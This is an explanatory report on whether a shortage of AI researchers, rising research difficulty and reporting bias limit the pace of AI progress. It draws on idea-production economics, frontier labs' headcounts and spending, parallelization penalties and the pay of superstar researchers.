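# Whether researcher supply and research difficulty limit the pace of AI progress

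## What it means for researchers or difficulty to limit AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems able to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, answering questions or proving theorems. Most of its recent progress has come from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

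A frontier lab uses researchers, computing power and data to build better models. Computing power gets most of the attention as a limit on progress, but there are other possible limits. Too few people may be able to do the research. The research may be getting harder because the easy discoveries came first. Or researchers may publish their successes but not their failures, so others waste months repeating the failures. These explanations concern different parts of the process, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

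### Two routes to a more capable model

A lab can make a more capable model by using more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) or by finding methods that get more capability from the same compute. Progress in methods is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If reaching some level took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

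Gains in efficiency and training compute multiply. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho calls the product "effective compute". A lab that triples its efficiency and doubles its training compute has six times as much effective compute as before.

Researchers matter to both routes, but more to better methods than to growth in training compute. Compute growth depends mostly on money, chip factories and electricity, though researchers are needed to get a very large training run to work at all. Research also helps indirectly, because better models attract the revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Better methods, such as a new network design, a cleaner dataset or a different training recipe, come from research almost by definition.

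Gains from new ideas are hard to separate from gains from data and chips. Ho argues that much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as filtered web text or text written by other models. He also points to experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave like this one, a lab that buys more chips will see its measured efficiency rise without any new ideas, and an analyst will wrongly credit researchers with the gain. The experiments were small, and Ho warns against relying too heavily on one paper. His best guess is that efficiency, including the effect of better data, rises tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to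 50.

### How progress is measured

Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires a measure of capability, usually scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark may distinguish between models for only months, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score.

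The index borrows its logic from school testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model must gain only about 13 points to climb from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. A statistical fit finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the benchmark scores. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, and Epoch sets its range by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) at 150.

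To estimate algorithmic efficiency from capability, Ho and colleagues first looked at families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Within a family, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and the slope shows how much compute alone contributes. They then subtracted compute's contribution from the improvement at the frontier and attributed the rest to better methods. On their original scale, the slope was 0.168 and the remainder was 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The slope came from only three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, and the resulting estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Much of the later argument about research difficulty depends on similarly uncertain estimates.

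### The equation for new ideas

Economists had a formula for the growth of knowledge long before anyone applied it to AI. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who wanted to explain the growth of whole economies. It is still the usual starting point: *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds on the same relation. For AI it reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

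A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. (Many versions of the equation put a constant in front, which only sets the units.) R is research effort, which is everything that goes into the search for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into human researchers, experimental compute (computing power for testing ideas rather than for training the released model), and the computing power that runs AI systems doing research.

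The exponent λ measures how much the output of new ideas rises when a lab adds effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the new ideas. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) argues that the increase is likely to be smaller because some of the extra researchers will duplicate what others are doing.

The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect the next ones, and two opposite forces go into it. Earlier ideas are tools for finding later ones, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect. Against that, he compares research to a pond with a limited stock of fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The balance is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate in percentage terms:

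(dA/dt) / A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, the two forces offset each other, and constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, constant effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year. If β is below zero, progress speeds up without any additional effort. When people say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that β is positive. β can be positive even if every discovery makes the next one a little easier, as long as it does not help enough to keep the percentage gain from falling.

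Suppose, for illustration, that β is one half. Once efficiency has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the original growth rate, since 4^(−1/2) is 1/2. To restore the original rate, the lab needs twice the effort if λ is 1, or four times the effort if λ is also one half.

Efficiency can therefore grow at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing too. Setting the growth rate constant and solving gives

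growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

and the ratio λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use this relation to read the return off two growth rates, though it holds exactly only when progress is steady. It has a consequence that is easy to miss in arguments about hiring. A lab that doubles its research effort once, and afterwards expands at its old rate, speeds up for a while and then settles back to the old pace, permanently ahead of where it would have been but no longer pulling away. Jones finds the same for economies: moving a larger share of people into research raises the level of income, not its long-run growth rate. For a lasting acceleration, effort itself has to grow faster.

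The equation is hard to test against data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that nobody knows exactly what to count as R. For computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count grows much faster than the broad one. Doubling the budget may also fail to double research effort, because it may raise salaries or bring in less productive people. They report that in many practical cases, no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This probably reflects poor data more than ineffective researchers, but it makes the equation more useful for keeping an argument consistent than for settling it.

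### When an input is a limiting factor

The exponents in the equation are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. If a lab hires 10% more researchers, buys no more chips, and its research effort rises by about 4%, the elasticity of research effort with respect to researchers is about 0.4. If 10% more experimental compute would have raised effort by 5%, the elasticity for compute is 0.5.

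An input is a limiting factor if increasing it would speed progress much more than increasing any other input by the same proportion. The imaginary lab has no limiting factor, because more researchers and more compute would help by similar amounts. If the figures had been 0.85 for researchers and 0.1 for compute, researchers would be the limiting factor.

People who say that AI "is limited by talent" may have this in mind, or they may mean one of three other things.

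People who say that researchers limit AI progress may mean that researchers are hard to find and expensive. That can be true even if hiring more of them would not change the pace much. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when that input rises by 1%. A very high salary is therefore weak evidence on its own that researchers have a high elasticity, because their share depends on total salaries relative to spending on chips. The rule assumes that the lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If it cannot find enough qualified people at any salary, the spending share will understate what another researcher is worth.

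The claim that a shortage of researchers limits AI progress may mean that one more researcher would speed it up. This is always true of any useful input, so the claim is informative only if it comes with an estimate of how much faster progress would be.

Saying that researchers limit AI progress may also mean that they set a ceiling, beyond which more of any other input would not help. This is a much stronger claim, and an example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how a ceiling can arise. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI systems make one step ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was. If they eliminate that step's compute use, the total falls to 50%, and it can't fall further until somebody improves the other step. Research would hit a ceiling in the same way if AI systems could do most of the work but still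 needed a person for some part, such as judging which ideas deserve a large experiment. Whether this happens depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

How much an input limits AI progress can change as the rest of the process changes. At a lab with idle chips, adding compute may barely speed up progress (an elasticity near zero). After a year of hiring, compute may be the limiting factor at the same lab.

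### Where supply, difficulty and reporting bias enter

A shortage of researchers can limit progress through research effort, R. If the number of capable people grows slowly and neither chips nor AI systems make up the difference, R grows slowly, and eventually so does efficiency. Even with plenty of recruits, people may duplicate work or wait for one another so much that adding more of them helps little, an effect captured by λ.

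Difficulty acts through β by raising the amount of every input that the next improvement requires. It is not itself an input, so it cannot strictly be a limiting factor. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported this rise in required inputs across a range of industries, products and firms, with research effort rising and output per researcher falling.

The effects of researcher supply and research difficulty depend on each other. If β were zero, a lab with a fixed staff would improve its methods by the same percentage every year, and a shortage of researchers would lower that percentage but not cause it to decline over time. With a positive β, the same lab's progress slows each year. Rising difficulty need not slow progress, however, if research effort grows fast enough to offset it. A steady trend in capability is therefore weak evidence that research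 is not getting harder, unless it is compared with data on effort over the same period. Even with those data, the exponents for crowding and rising difficulty are hard to separate, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes for the economy as a whole, because both appear as more effort for less result.

Reporting bias, the tendency to publish or stress successful results and leave out failed ones, can slow research. When a lab tries an idea, drops it and tells nobody, other labs may spend people and compute on the same idea, and that part of R produces nothing new. If the wasted share stays constant, say at a fifth, the effect resembles a permanently smaller workforce. Efficiency is lower than it could have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change. If the wasted share grows as more teams enter the field, the effect resembles a lower λ, and the long-run growth rate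 falls too.

Reporting bias can also make research look faster without changing its actual pace. The true A stays the same, but the figures analysts use to estimate it are wrong. For example, a developer that tests a model on twenty benchmarks and announces only the best eight makes the model look better than it is. This affects the trend less than individual scores, because an exaggeration of constant size cancels out when one year's figure is compared with the next. Measured growth is too high only if the exaggeration increases. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may pick their best scores, and says that Epoch counters this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which report all results, good or bad. Such checks can correct inflated scores, but they can't recover the months a team has spent on an idea that two other labs had already tried and dropped.

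## How many AI researchers there are and what they cost

The number of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) reports only 205 American doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2022. The pool is much larger if it includes the 1,484 people who earned doctorates in computer science that year, many of whom could do the same work, and the thousands of people trained in fields such as mathematics.

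Another approach is to count the people credited on a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) counts 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. It puts the two models three and a half years of AI progress apart, so the number of contributors roughly doubled each year.

The broadest count includes everyone a frontier lab employs, including salespeople and lawyers. It is the most common evidence on researcher supply, mainly because companies disclose it and journalists report it.

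### Staff at the frontier labs

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, though Fortune puts the later figure below 200. It had about 2,300 in December 2025 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes the last figure from the S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public. Headcount roughly tripled every year, on average, over the whole period.

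Other labs have grown more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year from 2023 to 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online post that compares several sets of headcounts, gets 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic from Epoch's data. Its own estimates are 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and only 1.4 for Google DeepMind. Estimates differ partly because market-research firms, which don't publish their methods, often report more employees than journalists do. DeepMind still had far more staff than OpenAI or Anthropic in September 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025), so its slow growth means the frontier workforce as a whole grows more slowly than the typical lab.

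Growth at one lab also overstates growth in the field. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic increases Anthropic's headcount without adding to the world's supply of researchers. A professor who joins a lab was already doing AI research, though the move may still speed progress if the lab offers far more computing power. A lab that keeps tripling also soon runs out of people to hire. At that rate, Anthropic would have about 143,000 employees by September 2029.

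### Why headcount is a poor proxy for researchers

Few of the jobs labs now advertise are for researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the positions that were open at the leading labs in March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

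Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, hires another 1,000 people, of whom only 12% are researchers. Its headcount doubles, but its research staff grows by 30%, from 400 to 520. An analyst who used headcount to measure research effort would think effort had doubled, and would wrongly conclude from the progress that followed that ideas had become much harder to find.

Job advertisements are an imperfect guide too. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and the people a company wants to hire next may differ from the staff it already has. Some engineering is also essential to research. Anthropic, for example, was looking for people to build the simulated tasks used to train its models.

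Headcounts also differ in what they cover. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of public reports, aims to count full-time permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors. For Google it counts only the main AI division, so it may miss the kinds of support staff that are included in OpenAI's total. Companies also differ in which work they outsource. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the number of researchers at frontier labs has grown as fast as total staff.

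### Training, retraining and migration

The supply of researchers grows when universities train more people or when people move into AI from other work. A single country can also attract researchers from abroad.

The Council of Economic Advisers found that job advertisements for AI software positions grew by an average of 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022. Over the same period, American bachelor's degrees relevant to AI software grew by an average of 8.2% a year, master's degrees by 8.5% and doctorates by 2.9%.

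Demand clearly grew faster than training, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The Council also reports that advertisements asking for AI skills rose by 257% between 2015 and 2023, or only 17% a year. Either the advertisements fell sharply in 2023 or the Council's two figures measure different things. The advertisements come from employers across the economy, many of which want to use AI but don't work on improving it.

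A deeper problem with the comparison is that degrees measure how many people enter the field each year, not how many work in it. Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers, and each year 1,500 join and 500 leave. The workforce will grow by 10% in the first year even if the number of degrees awarded each year stays the same. Growth of 2.9% in new doctorates is therefore weak evidence of how fast the number of researchers is growing.

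Doctoral training is still slow to expand. Students need years to finish, and according to the Council, some universities have more students interested in AI-related courses than they can serve. Labs may make this worse by hiring people who would have taught those students.

Moving people from other fields is faster. The Council counted degrees instead of current jobs partly because somebody with training in machine learning may work in finance today and move to an AI company when the pay is good enough. It judged 154 of 2,320 fields of study relevant to AI software or hardware. Some researchers don't need a degree, and OpenAI has hired a few straight from high school. These routes help explain how labs could double or triple their staff while the number of new doctorates barely rose. The degree figures don't measure how long a physicist or a financial analyst takes to become useful at a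 frontier lab.

Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States in 2022, by the Council's detailed count (its summary gives "nearly half"), compared with around 20% in other subjects. More than half of the non-citizens with AI doctorates who had left the country said that immigration problems were relevant to their decision. Among non-citizens with AI doctorates in the United States, 60% reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. Even so, the Council estimated that about as many people with AI-relevant doctorates entered the United States after graduating as left it.

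In 2022 China awarded 99% more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, up from 65% more in 2018. But the United States produced 90% more top AI researchers with doctorates than China did, so the number of doctorates is a poor guide to how many people can do frontier work. The Council counted researchers as top if NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted their papers. The share of these researchers working for American employers fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese employers rose from 11% to 28%. These figures predate most of the growth at frontier labs and any recent change in visa rules, so the balance may be quite different now.

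Migration matters more for competition between countries than for the worldwide pace of AI progress. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco doesn't change the world's supply of researchers. The move speeds up progress only if that person gets more done in the new place, perhaps because of better colleagues or more computing power.

### What labs spend on people and on computing

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is over $100,000 per employee per month, nearly two-thirds of it in company stock. The company spent several times as much on computing as on personnel.

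Cottier and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how labs divide their money. They studied the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They included the computing power for experiments, evaluation and the final training run, and spread the cost of the chips over their useful life. Research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, or 21% to 33% excluding stock. The common claim that about a third of the cost of a model goes to researchers comes from this estimate. The Council of Economic Advisers applies the 29% to 49% range to frontier labs in general, but Cottier and colleagues studied only four models and warned against extrapolating to later ones. They also thought Gemini's 49% was unusually high.

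Their figures also show that research labour became more expensive. The staff share of costs changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff costs must have risen about 20-fold. The number of contributors rose only 11-fold, so each contributor cost roughly twice as much, because of higher pay, more time on the project or both.

A 2026 breakdown by Epoch AI covers whole companies instead of single models. It includes Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

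| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | not separated | 86 | 48 |

Staff accounted for 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. Anthropic's share appears higher, at 30%, but Epoch calculated it by subtracting its estimates of computing costs from total expenses, so it also includes rent, marketing and all other non-computing costs. Epoch also relied on press reports of the company's projections and calls the result somewhat speculative.

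Anthropic's filing later showed higher total costs. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, which implies costs of $12.65 billion. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion of this on computing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, leaving about $5.35 billion. Staff account for only part of this remainder, which also includes marketing and the cut that other companies take for reselling Anthropic's models. It may also include the $1.5 billion that Fortune reports Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit.

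Figures for 2026 put researchers' share of Anthropic's combined spending on researchers and research computing at 34% at most. Hale gives personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months, so the first half of the year accounts for about $3.1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of computing costs in the same half-year went to training, research and internal use. The 34% limit assumes that every Anthropic employee is a researcher. If researchers account for half of the payroll, their share is about 21%.

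That share is probably falling. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half. All personnel accounted for about 15% of combined spending on people and computing that quarter, down from about 26% in the first half.

Much less is public about OpenAI. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to accounts leaked to the press and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, and the rest covered staff and everything else.

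### From spending to the value of another researcher

The rule that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity holds only for a lab that spends efficiently. Such a lab gets as much research from its last dollar on people as from its last dollar on computing. If it didn't, it could do more research on the same budget by moving money from one to the other. Let a researcher cost w and a unit of computing power cost c. The condition is then

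(extra research from one more researcher) / w = (extra research from one more unit of computing) / c

An input's elasticity is the extra research from one more unit, multiplied by the number of units the lab has and divided by total research. With L researchers and E units of computing, the condition becomes

elasticity for researchers / elasticity for computing = wL / cE

The right-hand side is spending on researchers divided by spending on computing. If doubling both inputs would double research effort, the two elasticities add up to one, and each equals its input's share of spending.

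If researchers' share is 34%, the upper limit for Anthropic, doubling the number of researchers alone would raise research effort by about 27%, because 2^0.34 is 1.27. Doubling research computing alone would raise it by 58%. Both figures assume the elasticities stay the same over a very large change, which they probably wouldn't. On this measure, researchers are useful but are not Anthropic's limiting factor.

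One of several reasons to doubt the measure is that hiring may push up everybody's pay. If a lab has to raise salaries by 5% to attract 10% more researchers, and gives existing staff the same raise, its salary bill rises by 15.5%. Each new researcher then costs the lab about one and a half times the old salary. The lab will stop hiring when another researcher is worth no more than that, so the last researcher it hires is worth more than their salary. With this correction, a spending share of 21% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.29.

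A lab has a more serious problem if it can't hire the researchers it wants at any price. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its payroll for the next quarter was just over 1% of that, according to figures thezvi quotes, so lack of money clearly isn't stopping it from hiring more researchers. Suitable candidates may be scarce, or the company may need time to absorb new people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to around 950 that year and had deliberately slowed hiring in the later months to protect quality, according to Contrary Research.

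But computing power is also hard to get. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as Tom's Hardware reports, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its computing bill today therefore reflects what managers expected a year or more ago. If a lab can't freely buy either input, the ratio of its spending on the two is weak evidence of which one it needs more.

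Paying employees partly in stock makes the calculation even less certain. If only a third of Anthropic's personnel costs are in cash, people account for about 5% of its combined cash spending on people and computing. Leaving stock out would be wrong for a company with plenty of cash, because shares given to employees are a real cost to the other owners. But the value of those shares depends on what investors think of the company, which can change quickly even when researchers' contributions don't.

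Competition can also push pay above the value of what a researcher adds to progress. A lab may pay partly to keep someone, especially a star researcher, from joining a rival. This may make sense for the lab even if the field would advance at much the same pace wherever that person worked.

### The case for and against a shortage

In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found little evidence of a large and urgent gap in AI skills. It expected the supply of software developers and data scientists to catch up with demand soon, and saw no evidence of a gap in less technical work such as project management. David Autor, an economist at MIT, argued that most AI tools don't take years to learn, whereas training a surgeon takes five to ten years.

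CSET concluded that any shortage was probably in a small set of highly specialised roles, such as research scientists. A lab needs such people to improve a frontier model, though a bank can often use AI without them. CSET's finding is therefore evidence against a general shortage of AI skills, but it doesn't rule out a shortage that could slow AI progress. It also predates most of the hiring at frontier labs.

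Pay is the usual evidence that researchers have become scarcer since then. A survey cited by the Council of Economic Advisers found that salaries for AI professionals rose by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022, a fairly modest rise given how quickly demand was growing. By 2026 the average Anthropic employee cost well over a million dollars a year. But much of that may reflect the company's success, since most of the pay is in stock, and the average includes people who do no research.

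The speed of hiring is evidence against a severe shortage of researchers, because labs that couldn't find capable people would struggle to double or triple their staff each year. But the labs may have grown mostly by hiring people who aren't researchers. Research jobs were a small share of the vacancies that Denain and Hutcheson counted. This may mean that labs have nearly all the researchers they can use, or that they find senior researchers through personal contacts and don't advertise.

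Experienced researchers are probably scarce. Any one lab can get more of them by paying more than its competitors, but the supply for the whole field depends on how quickly newcomers learn to do frontier research, which figures on degrees, vacancies and pay don't measure. The elevenfold rise in contributors between GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggests that many people can learn to do useful work on a frontier model within a few years, but the contributor lists don't show how much of the progress came from a handful of people.

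## Whether a few exceptional researchers matter more than numbers

A lab with twice as many researchers will probably make less than twice as many discoveries, because people who work at the same time often have the same ideas, and finding a method a second time adds nothing. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers will cover 9.6 different ideas on average, and twenty will cover 18.2, nearly double. But 100 researchers will cover 63 ideas and 200 will cover only 87, so doubling the number of researchers then adds just 37%. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of one more equally good researcher falls exponentially for much the same reason. Real researchers talk to each other and have different interests,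 so they should overlap less than random pickers do.

Some steps also have to happen in order. If a ten-week project includes a four-week training run, and the team can't plan its next step until the run ends, more people can shorten only the other six weeks. Even unlimited hiring would therefore speed the project up by at most a factor of 2.5. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

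Larger teams spend more time keeping their members informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and twenty form 190. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a similar reason for keeping his company's new research group small. Hundreds or thousands of people can improve Instagram at once, he said, but research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in its head (이, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*).

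The extra researchers may also be less capable. If a lab's first 100 researchers each do one unit of work and the next 100 each do 0.6, doubling the staff raises the total by only 60%, before any loss from duplication or waiting. According to 이, a recruiter at the agency Razoroo estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can develop and deploy a large foundation model. This is a rough guess from someone who is paid to recruit such people. It also counts only those who have already done the work, so it gives little indication of how many others could learn.

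### The arithmetic of the parallelization penalty

The parallelization penalty is the loss from duplicated work and waiting. It is measured by the exponent λ in the equation for new ideas. If a lab multiplies its research effort by k, its rate of discovery rises by a factor of k^λ. There is no penalty when λ is 1, and the penalty grows as λ falls.

| λ | Rate of discovery after effort doubles | Rate after effort rises tenfold | Increase in effort that doubles the rate |
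|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 2× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 3.16× | 4× |
| 0.2 | 1.15× | 1.58× | 32× |

These figures apply to a lab that increases researchers and experimental compute together, and hiring alone has a smaller effect. At the upper limit for Anthropic, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by about 27%. With a λ of 0.5, the rate of discovery would rise by only about an eighth.

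Lower average quality differs from crowding because weaker recruits add less research effort to begin with. But an analyst who measures effort by headcount can't distinguish the two, and will attribute the disappointing results to a low λ.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for frontier AI research. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined estimates from the economic growth literature and found an average of about 0.2, which implies a very heavy penalty. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, and lower in those that covered only rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias, so the average may be inaccurate. It is a poor guide to a single lab, where managers can stop two teams from running the same experiment, but it may be a better guide to the whole field, because rival labs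 hide their work from each other.

### Better ways of dividing the work

The formula oddly implies that, if λ is 0.5, a lab that multiplied its research effort by about 133,000 could make a year's progress in a day. A lower λ would raise the effort required but not rule this out.

Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a lab can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods that let people divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. If a lab can use 1,000 researchers and has 800, hiring 200 more will help. Hiring another 1,000 after that will achieve nothing until somebody finds a better way to organise them, which also takes research.

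Trammell thinks that in the past these methods usually improved fast enough that a lack of research inputs limited progress more than the methods did. This is his judgement, and he gives no estimate. His view is plausible for human researchers, since even a lab that triples its staff every year has months to learn how to manage the new people.

The balance could change if AI systems did the research and their number grew much faster than any human workforce. Trammell describes three outcomes. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

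AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share records of every experiment. But copies also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The test would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

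### Research taste and the superstar effect

A lab can try to hire better researchers instead of many more of them. AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. This ability is valuable because labs have too little computing power to test every idea.

Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good one from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because both get the same two insights.

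The example assumes that the two researchers find exactly the same insights. If each found two and only one insight was common to both, they would find three between them, as many as the exceptional researcher. So whether more researchers can replace an exceptional one depends partly on how differently they think, which also affects the parallelization penalty.

A small advantage in research taste can be worth millions of dollars a year. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If one person's judgement made that computing 1% more productive, the gain would be worth $41 million a year, though colleagues would hardly notice the difference. Few people influence a lab's whole research budget, but someone who directed a tenth of it with the same skill would still add about $4 million.

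Economists call this the superstar effect, after work by Sherwin Rosen. It arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and several weaker workers can't replace one better worker. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do. Epoch AI reports that an American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. AI researchers fit the pattern too, since ChatGPT's almost one billion users all rely on the same few models.

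Epoch puts the pay of superstar researchers at over $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. Because of the superstar effect, a researcher who is twice as good could earn far more than twice as much, so the pay gap is weak evidence of how much better the superstars are.

Researchers may also differ greatly in ability. Research requires several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating thousands of chips, and their effects on productivity may multiply rather than add. A person who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five such skills would then be 7.6 times as productive. Epoch raises this possibility but knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. The available tests use small, isolated tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and many people.

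Epoch expects the superstar effect to grow as researchers spend more time directing AI systems. Figures Meta gave investors are consistent with this. According to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026), output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, while the heaviest users of AI tools had raised theirs by 80% in a year. But these are Meta's own measures of engineering output, and engineers who were already improving quickly may have been the keenest to adopt the tools.

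### What the pay offers show

The best-known offers came from Meta, which began recruiting for its superintelligence group in June 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta called this exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he had received no such bonus. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, reportedly received an offer of more than $200 million over several years, and took it. Storyboard18, citing a New York Times story, reported that the package for Matt Deitke, then 24, was about $250 million over four years.

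The largest reported offer is $1.5 billion, from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026) describes this as the value of his contract. But 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the figure assumed top bonuses and a strong share price, and that Tulloch turned the offer down. He joined Meta months later for undisclosed pay and left in September 2026.

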